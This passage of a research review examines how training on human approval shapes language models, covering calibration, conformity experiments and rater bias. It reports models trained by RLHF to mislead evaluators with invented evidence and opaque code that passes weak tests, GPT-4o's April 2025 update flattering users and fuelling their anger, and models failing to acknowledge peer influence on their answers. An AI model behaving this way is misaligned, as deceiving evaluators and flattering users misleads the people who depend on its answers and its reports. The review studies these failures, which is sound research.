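Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of open models on commonsense questions. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning stated a wide range of confidence, while the versions with preference training mostly gave figures near the top of the scale. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence became a worse guide to how accurate the answers were.

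Models can also become overconfident without being trained on human approval. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds overconfidence in models that were rewarded only for correct answers and so got no credit for admitting doubt.

Leng and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. The other left the reward model alone. It removed the confidence statement, scored the rest of the answer, and then adjusted the score:

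adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse.

Both methods improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the first reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. But neither method uses the correct answers. Both train the model to be confident when its answer is likely to win approval, so they could still reward it for being confidently wrong on questions where most raters share a misconception.

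### Persuasive polish

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained Llama-2-7B on this task twice, once with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena.

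Their second task was programming. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for it, but evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program by running two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

They then recruited people to judge 250 questions per task, using answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Nobody knew which version had produced an answer, and correct judgements earned more money. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it changed the evaluators' judgements considerably:

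| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on those from before training, so carelessness does not explain this. The trained models' answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer obvious contradictions. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues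 rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment left the model little to learn except persuasion. The training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

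They then restored the full stories for both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

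According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards limited information as part of a realistic evaluation. Raters often can't check an answer, but a developer would normally try to give the model and the reward model the text that a question is about. The original results are therefore better evidence about training in which nobody can check the answer than about ordinary approval training. When checking is possible, being right may be the easier way to score well.

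Chandna and colleagues' challenge is also incomplete, because they reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

### What happened when developers corrected for length

Raters can also see an answer's length without checking its content, and a long answer looks thorough. Developers have worked to remove the preference for long answers, but Fein and colleagues show that some have overcorrected. They gave reward models a correct and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The correct solution was either similar in length to the wrong one or padded to nearly three times that length. An older reward model, released in 2023, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct solution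 when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was padded.

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that requires no retraining. They average the reward model's internal activations for long answers and for short ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. Subtracting the component along that direction from an answer's activations before scoring removes much of the length bias. The same method, applied to hedging, reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models. The corrected models still preferred unhedged answers when they could judge a question correctly, but preferred hedged ones when they could not. Accuracy on a general test fell by less than one percentage point.

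The method could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected rewards. Strong reward models still penalize hedging, but the old preference for longer answers has largely disappeared or reversed.

### Familiarity

People tend to like what they have met before, and to find text more believable when it is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a model trained only to predict text, and treat that model as the reference model. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, their reward is

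r(y) = u(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Approval training then leads to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ e^(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so answers that were already common become more common.

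Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs where both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, they tested whether typicality predicted which answer people rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one text-only model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. In four other data sets, people or language models preferred the more typical answer 54% to 62% of the time, but those comparisons did not hold correctness constant.

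This can create an apparent majority. Suppose the reference model has two ways of describing the handshake grip and uses the more common one 60% of the time, and raters consider them equally good advice. With α = 0.57, the common wording gets an extra reward of 0.57 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.23, which means 56% of raters would choose it. At β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. The odds of the common wording rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the trained model uses it 94% of the time.

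The calculation would be the same if the two answers recommended different grips and raters were evenly divided on which was better. The model would appear to have adopted its raters' majority opinion, even though they had none and it had only exaggerated an imbalance it learned from text. This has the mathematical form of conformist copying, with γ as the exponent, except that the shares are of the reference model's answers rather than the raters' opinions.

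An exponent of 6.7 is too high for long answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), but the formula uses the total log-probability of the answer. For 100-token answers, the equivalent α is 0.0057, so γ is only about 1.06 at β = 0.1. The effect can still be large, because long answers differ much more in total probability. If a reward model reproduced the 59% preference exactly, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more typical answer over the other by more than 30.

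The estimate may also include a preference for clear writing, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may be more predictable.

Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost variety by changing the prompt. Five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one, about a fork in the road. When the prompt instead asked for several jokes with their probabilities, the model gave five different ones. In creative writing, this method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The model can therefore still produce less typical answers, but typicality bias may not be what suppressed them, because the method could work whatever had narrowed the output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests another cause, the instruction tuning itself. In its tests, tuned models gave the same option in more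 than 94% of calls when all the options should have been equally likely.

A model that produces familiar text does not necessarily share people's tendency to judge familiar claims as truer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that in simulated news feeds, repeating a post raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of it on every measure but did not make GPT-5-nano rate it as more truthful.

### Content biases that may come from the text

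Language models also have content biases that nobody has traced to raters. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, and then summarise that. They used material from five earlier experiments with people and ran each chain five times.

In its summaries, ChatGPT kept much the same kinds of content as people do. It kept more negative details than positive ones, more social information than other facts, and more warnings of danger than neutral product information. It also favoured details that fitted gender stereotypes. In one story, a man was "taking an old woman's bag", which could mean helping her or robbing her, and ChatGPT usually summarised this as robbery.

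Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these biases to the training text, which was written and passed on by people with the same biases. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from that of later training. They describe human feedback as new in GPT-4, although OpenAI had already used it to train the first ChatGPT. To isolate the effect of approval training, researchers would have to run the same chains on a model immediately before and after that stage.

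Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, come closer to such a test. They passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, in which models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from the text. They estimated the value each property of the text was moving towards. If a property's final value is I plus s times its initial value, and s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves it towards I/(1 − s). Rude or disrespectful language, for example, moved quickly towards zero.

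In a comparison of the base and finished versions of two models, the finished versions tended towards shorter and more difficult text, while the end points for rudeness and for positive or negative tone hardly changed. A simple preference for long answers would not produce shorter text. The finished versions had also had supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot show which changes came from training on human approval.

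## What trained models do when shown a majority

The most direct test of conformist bias is to show a model what others think, vary how many of them hold a view, and record how often the model adopts it. The majority in these tests is the one shown in the prompt, not a majority of the human raters.

### The shape of the curve

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, ran this test on ten chat models. In each simulated group, all agents used the same model, and half started with each of two opinions. The opinions were meaningless single letters, so neither was right. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of "all your friends" with the letter each supported, and replied with its own choice. The list left out the agent's own earlier opinion. The researchers also swapped the letters at random to cancel out any bias a model had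 toward one of them.

In nine of the ten models, the chance of adopting an opinion followed an S-shaped curve. If p is the share of the others who support the opinion, the curve is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(k(2p − 1))]

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, and 2p − 1 is the opinion's lead, which is 0 at an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. De Marzo and colleagues call k the majority force. (They write it as β, which here means the KL penalty.) At k = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very large k it joins even the narrowest majority. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

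ln(P/(1 − P)) = 2k(2p − 1)

Near an even split, each extra percentage point of support raises the chance of adoption by k points. Proportional copying raises it by one point, so the curve is steeper only if k is above 1. The conformity exponent θ is the slope of the power form at an even split, so θ and k are equal there. An option with 60% support is chosen about 60% of the time at k = 1, 69% at k = 2 and 82% at k = 3.75.

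Physicists use the same equation for atoms in a magnet that align with one another, and order begins to appear by itself at k = 1. Any majority shrinks when k is below 1, because it attracts a smaller share of agents than it already has. When k is above 1, a small lead grows, but it may stop short of unanimity, because an agent facing a unanimous group still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2k)). At k = 1.5 this probability is about 5%, and the group settles at a split of roughly 93 to 7. For N agents to agree completely, the expected number of dissenters, about N e^(−2k), has to fall to around one. This requires a k of about (ln N)/2, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

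In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models k, which measures how strongly a model follows the majority, fell as the group grew. Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. A careful learner would follow the majority more strongly in a larger group, since 60% of 500 people is better evidence than 60% of ten. Miscounting does not seem to explain the fall in k, because the models' performance on simple counting tasks hardly changed with the length of the list.

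The more capable of these models therefore meet the formal definition of conformist bias, at least when they have no prior view. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether they valued green energy, and told each model its previous answer and the percentage of its peers who had answered the opposite. The response was again S-shaped, but models switched at widely different points. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched even when only a minority did. The switching point depends on how much weight a model gives its earlier answer, so a model that switches only when a large majority disagrees can still be strongly conformist, as people were in the line-judging experiments.

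### Conformist bias in a naming game

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, found the same bias in a setting with much weaker social cues than a list of friends' opinions. They used a naming game, in which a population has to settle on a name for something. Agents met in random pairs. One agent chose one of three meaningless five-letter labels, and the other added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. The prompt described the remembered labels as coming from earlier partners, but it set no goal of agreement and offered no reward. When every agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 and began with an empty memory, the population still settled on one label, which was determined by chance.

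The researchers then compared the labels that agents chose with the contents of their memories. For two labels, their formula is

P = p + w p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is a label's share of the agent's memory. This is the Boyd-Richerson equation with w in place of D, so w = 0 again means proportional copying. A separate term accounts for repeating the most recent label, so that this habit does not inflate w. The table gives the fitted values for three families of open models, with the predicted response to a 60% majority in brackets.

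| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 (77%) | 3.19 (75%) | 2.52 (72%) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 (74%) | 1.55 (67%) | 0.22 (61%) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 (74%) | 1.92 (69%) | 0.80 (64%) |

All nine models were conformist, and the bias grew with size in every family. Seven of them exceeded w = 1, the strongest conformity that the original mathematical model allows. At such values, the equation gives probabilities above 100% for large majorities. With w = 3.44, for example, an agent would adopt a label chosen by 80% of the group 113% of the time. The figures are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for describing how they respond across all majority sizes. In the commercial families, the same method could not distinguish the large models from the medium ones.

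Minegishi and colleagues designed the game to test which model's label wins in a mixed population. Three models each ran a third of the agents, and each agent's memory started full of its own model's label. In all seven families they tried, the most capable model's label won most often. They attribute this to the larger models amplifying whatever dominates their memory. At first that is their own label, so they keep repeating it while the smaller models drift. A strong conformist bias can therefore make an agent look stubborn. The researchers estimated w from the same games whose outcomes it is meant to explain, so its fit to those outcomes is a consistency check rather than an independent prediction.

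One conjecture is that the bias toward the majority comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to continue patterns in its prompt. Language models contain circuits that copy from earlier text, and larger models generally use their context more consistently. If so, a model could be conformist without having learned anything about other people's approval.

### When the majority is wrong

In these games, a model has no reason to go against the majority. In other experiments, it can answer correctly on its own, so its own judgement counts too. Most of those experiments use unanimous peers, as Asch did, so they cannot measure the exponent.

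Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, asked a range of models 3,299 reasoning questions, first alone and then after six simulated peers had answered. When all six peers gave a wrong answer, Llama3-70B missed 14.7% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, and GPT-4o missed 24.4%. The average for the largest models of five families was 23.5%. These figures include wrong answers that the peers had not given, and the models answered with some randomness, so a few of the changes would probably have happened without peers.

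Smaller models conformed to the majority far more often. Qwen2-7B missed about 95% of the questions it could otherwise answer, compared with 29% for Qwen2-72B. In the naming game, by contrast, larger models followed majorities more closely. The difference may arise because an agent in the naming game has only its memory to go on, while a model answering a reasoning question also has its own solution, which is probably firmer in a larger model. Larger models may therefore have both a higher conformity exponent and a lower weight on others' answers.

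Weng and colleagues also varied how many peers were wrong. In one version, the peers answered several earlier questions correctly and then gave the same wrong answer to the last. GPT-4o missed 37.9% of known questions when all six peers were wrong, and 17.3% when three were wrong and three were right. The second case had no majority, and its two groups had different track records, because the three peers who were right on the last question had been wrong on the earlier ones. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the number of wrong peers with the effect of the peers' track records.

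In one version of the same experiments, the peers answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six to three. The model was rejecting a correct majority, perhaps because the peers had been wrong before, so the rate here is closer to a measure of distrust than of conformity. With no earlier questions, the number of wrong peers had little effect on Llama3-70B and a large effect on Qwen2-72B.

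*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) followed Asch's design more closely. It tested 12 open models on questions from nine tasks, including a text version of the line-judging task, and kept only the questions each model could answer correctly alone. Seven peers then gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time, compared with about 32% in Asch's human trials. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, raised the average with a rate of 40.8%, while the other eleven averaged about 11%.

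Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the average to 6.7%. In the version where peers had earned trust before giving a wrong answer, Weng and colleagues asked models to re-evaluate their answers. This lowered GPT-4o's rate from 37.9% to 11.0% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

Researchers also cannot rely on a model's own account of why it changed its answer. Weng and colleagues asked models about answers that had followed the peers or shifted under their influence. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and GPT-4o in only 17 of 258.

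### Who is in the majority

Soffer and colleagues also changed who the peers were. In the simplest version, one sentence assigned the model to Group Blue, and a label placed each peer in Group Blue or Group Green. The groups had no other meaning. The models adopted a wrong answer from seven Blue peers 16.4% of the time and from seven Green peers 4.2% of the time. A 1990 experiment on people found the same pattern with a larger gap: 58% conformed to their own group and 8% to the other. The models also followed other AI systems more often (17.4%) than they followed people (11.8%).

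In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter who gave the right answer reduced conformity to about 5.5%, but a correct dissenter did not reliably reduce it in the models. Averaged over three kinds of group, a dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct dissenter from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the wrong majority were outsiders, a correct dissenter from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. Reasoning removed most of these effects.

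Weng and colleagues saw something similar without group labels. Llama3.1-405B missed 15.3% of known questions when six previously reliable peers were all wrong, but 29.7% when one of the six gave the right answer. A model that responded only to the share of peers holding each view would miss more questions when all six were wrong.

### How plausible the majority's answer is

Recent frontier models also follow majorities, as long as the majority's answer is one they might have given anyway. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to measure how often it used each word. It then chose from four options, two plausible words and two fillers, first alone and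 then after other participants had all picked the plausible word it chose less often.

When both words were among those the model had often used, one participant raised the share of the less common word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. The first five participants accounted for most of that increase. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Words that the model had never produced gained 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite, 24 if they were moderately close, and nothing if they were far from it.

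The models may still have given a majority just as much weight when its answer was implausible. Suppose ten participants who give the same word always multiply the model's odds of choosing it by ten. A word that the model would choose 30% of the time alone rises to 81%. A word that it would choose once in 10,000 times rises to about one in 1,000, which 100 trials would usually miss. The same influence can therefore produce a large change or one too small to detect, just as a firm answer can hide the influence of a user's remark. Either way, a false majority is most dangerous where a model already finds the false answer plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could exploit this by leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps.

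### Information and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. Informational conformity means following others because the others may know something, as when a beginner who is unsure how to hold a ping-pong paddle copies the club's usual grip. Normative conformity means following others to avoid conflict or win acceptance. A club member who prefers a different grip, for example, might use the usual one only when the others are watching.

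In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative conformity using a question with no right answer. Six models had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt assigned each model a private preference and reported that several other participants favoured the other fruit. Four of the six models voted with the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Five conformed more when told that the vote would count in a performance review. Those five also conformed more when told that the others had seen the room and noted its colour and lighting, which gave the others relevant information. Llama-3.1-8B did not change its vote in any of these conditions.

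The models thus respond to social circumstances that provide no evidence about which choice is better, but this does not show that they want acceptance. People often write about voters who go along with the majority in public, and a model could reproduce that pattern without wanting acceptance. Bito and colleagues report that the named ballot and the extra information changed the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B in different directions in its earlier layers. This is weak evidence of two kinds of conformity, because the added sentences differed in meaning and would probably have changed the activations differently anyway. The main experiment also used only one scenario, and most models ran with little or no randomness, so repeating each prompt 120 times added less evidence than 120 independent trials would have.

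The same study has one of the clearer tests of prestige bias in models. Some prompts included a record of past meetings in which other participants had repeatedly endorsed one speaker on matters such as the colour of a wall. Unlike a professor's title, these endorsements gave no direct evidence of expertise. Four of the six models followed that speaker's choice of fruit more often than the choice of a speaker who wasn't in the record. In three models, part of the influence passed to another speaker who wore a shirt of the same colour, though one model showed the reverse.

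### Whether approval training is responsible

All of these studies tested finished models, and none compared a model immediately before and after approval training, so they cannot show where the behavior came from.

Soffer and colleagues argue that training on human approval poorly explains these habits. Raters reward answers that please the person asking, but the peers in these prompts are third parties, and the model is not rewarded for pleasing them. A model trained to defer to people should also follow human majorities most closely, but these models followed AI majorities more. Nor would learning to please people explain why the models trusted Group Green less than unlabeled peers. The researchers think the models more likely learned these habits from text, in which people often trust insiders and doubt strangers.

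The first of these arguments is the weakest. The peers' answers reach the model in the user's message, so a model trained to agree with users might take them as a hint about the answer the user expects. These experiments didn't separate the majority's influence from the user's, because the user never stated a view opposed to the majority's.

Copying from context explains the naming game well, but it doesn't explain why the models followed one group of peers about four times as often as the other. Seven peers who all answer "C" put the same letter in the prompt seven times, whether they belong to Group Blue or Group Green. The models must therefore also use information about who gave the answers. They could have learned this from text, from later training or from both, as seems to have happened with their deference to experts.

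Researchers could test these explanations on the published training stages of OLMo-2 and Tülu-3. They could show every version the same lists of letters, described in some prompts as friends' opinions and in others as balls drawn from a bag, and estimate k for each description. If the base model had a similar k for both, that would support the copying explanation. If k for friends' opinions rose only at the preference stage, that would point to preference training. If it rose only when the preferences came from people, that would point to human approval.

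## Whose approval counts: frequent, self-selected and strategic raters

Standard training ignores who gave each rating, so somebody who rates a hundred answers has a hundred times the influence of somebody who rates one. Training therefore amplifies a preference share weighted by how many ratings each person gives, not the simple fraction of raters used so far.

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users favour the pen grip, and they rate four times as often as the other 70%. For every 70 ratings from the handshake players there are 30 × 4 = 120 from the pen-grip players, who therefore supply about 63% of the total. In general, if a fraction s of users holds a view and those users rate f times as often as everyone else, the weighted share p_w is given by

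p_w / (1 − p_w) = f × s / (1 − s)

Training then raises these odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, with an evenly divided reference model, the trained model would recommend the pen grip 99.5% of the time. If everyone had rated equally often, it would recommend it 0.02% of the time. The model would recommend the pen grip more than half the time once the minority who prefer it rate more than about 2.3 times as often as the others.

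A group can have influence out of proportion to its size if its members rate more often than others, if they are more inclined to rate answers that please or annoy them, or if they exaggerate their preferences to steer the result. Counting each person once would correct for frequent rating, but it would not bring in people who never rate or stop anyone from exaggerating.

### How concentrated ratings are

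The best measurements come from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people. The most active fifth gave about 80% of the ratings, so its members rated on average about 16 times as often as the other raters, well above the fourfold difference in the example.

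Concentrated rating skews the outcome only if the most active raters hold a different mix of opinions from everybody else. Suppose 60% of the active fifth and 22.5% of the others hold a view. Then 30% of people hold it, but they give 52.5% of the ratings, and training at β = 0.1 would raise the view's share to 73% of the output. On Community Notes, the most active raters were considerably more polarised politically than the rest. X shows a note to the public only when raters who have usually disagreed both find it helpful, a rule meant to prevent one side from dominating. Even so, when Nudo and colleagues reran X's published algorithm without some of the raters, they found that a note's visibility often depended on a few dozen very active people.

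Data on AI systems are scarcer and less alarming. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the voting site of that name, reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That averages fewer than three each, though there could still be a small core of heavy voters. *3D Arena* (2025) reports how votes were distributed among users of a similar site that compares AI-generated 3D objects. The median user cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2, and the paper concludes that no small group of "super voters" dominated. Still, the 3.7% of users who cast more than 50 votes must have supplied at least 12% of the total.

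Harder voting procedures may concentrate votes among fewer users. *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?* (2009) compared online communities and found that a very small portion of users gave most of the votes on a site with an elaborate voting procedure. Votes were less concentrated on the film site IMDb, where voting was easier. A thumbs-up button takes one click, so chatbot ratings could be less concentrated than written feedback.

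Frequent users seem to rate more. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons, though the association was weak. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but these were early adopters recruited online, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users.

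Nobody appears to have measured whether the most frequent raters have outsized influence on deployed chatbots, so this remains an inference. The arithmetic behind it is sound, and the concentration of activity among a few users is well documented elsewhere, but developers do not publish how many ratings each user gives or how active users' opinions differ from other people's. A developer could test the inference by training one model on all its ratings and another on the same ratings, reweighted so that each person has equal total weight.

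### Who bothers to rate

Most answers get no rating. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a study of an early public chatbot from Meta, reports a higher rate, with users liking 3% to 4% of turns and disliking about 3%. Crowdworkers who reviewed those ratings agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

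People who rate answers are probably unusually pleased or unusually annoyed. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a chatbot from an earlier filing of their own. Only 34% of its ratings were positive, although they estimated that 83% of its answers were satisfactory. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to respond. The ratings alone cannot confirm this, because 34% would also be positive if only 34% of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to respond. In simulations, their correction came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure when they supplied rough outside knowledge of response rates. Without it, their estimates missed by 22 to 33 points.

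However, a general tendency to complain doesn't necessarily distort training. Suppose 80% of users like one answer and 60% like another, and unhappy users are nine and a half times as likely to rate either. The approval figures drop to 30% and 14%, but the gap between the answers' log-odds, which is what a reward model learns, stays the same. Training is distorted when people are more likely to rate some kinds of answer than others. If the second answer is warm and personal, and people who like it are five times as likely to rate it as people who like the first answer are to rate that one, its approval rises from 14% to 44%, above the first answer's 30%, even though fewer users like it.

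Copying an answer, which some developers treat as a sign of approval, is a similarly uneven signal. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people copy satisfying answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from open conversation, even when they enjoyed it. A reward model trained to treat uncopied answers as disliked would therefore undervalue good conversation.

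Paid raters have to judge whatever they are given, so their moods have less effect on which answers get rated. Selection happens instead when raters are hired. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that developers have often relied on crowdworkers, technology workers and university students from rich Western countries. Even the 75-country survey they analysed included only English-speaking crowdworkers.

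Developers may narrow the pool further to get consistent ratings. In the position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that companies choose raters with similar backgrounds and give more weight to those who agree with the others. They estimate that a typical pool has about 1,000 people but present no measurements. If 70% of raters hold one view, each of them agrees with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, while a minority rater does so 30% of the time. Weighting raters by agreement gives the majority a total weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the minority 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the majority's share rises from 70% to 84%. This is the power form of conformist copying with an exponent of 2, and it occurs before training begins.

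### What happened when developers trained on users' reactions

People using Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can put a heart on a message, and do so for about one message in a thousand, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They counted every message without a heart as a failure, so the model could not distinguish a disliked answer from one that nobody had reacted to.

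They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no weight, a moderate weight or a large weight on this reward, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the reward, but its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The heavily weighted version received 28% more hearts, which was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

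The models had become more cheerful, and the gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They had also learned to say "bye" more often. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing the word were twice as likely as others to have one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the heavily weighted version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Reactions to a tiny fraction of messages had changed how the model talked to everyone. Han and colleagues do not report how many hearts each user gave, so it is unclear whether a few enthusiasts supplied most of them.

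OpenAI's trouble with user feedback was more public. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

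OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and to how recent the training data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

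The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI gave that more weight. Such trials are a poor safeguard against a model that has learned to win approval, because they rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training.

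In its first account, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials went well. It also planned an optional early testing phase.

The episode is good evidence that adding user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model, but weaker evidence about which users caused it. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and neither account gives the weight of the new signal or the number of users who supplied the ratings. The approval could have come evenly from the whole user base.

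### Raters who want to steer the result

A rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than an honest rater would. Suppose 30% of raters slightly prefer the pen grip and would honestly choose it in 60% of comparisons, while the other 70% choose it in 40%. The pen grip then wins 46% of comparisons. If the first group chooses it every time, without changing their opinions or rating more often, it wins 58%. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that recommends both options equally often, the pen grip's share of the trained model's recommendations rises from 17% to 96%.

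A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One is the method from Chakraborty and colleagues, which trains for whichever group is worst served. With the other, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the raters as a group. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everybody else gains influence over the final model by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

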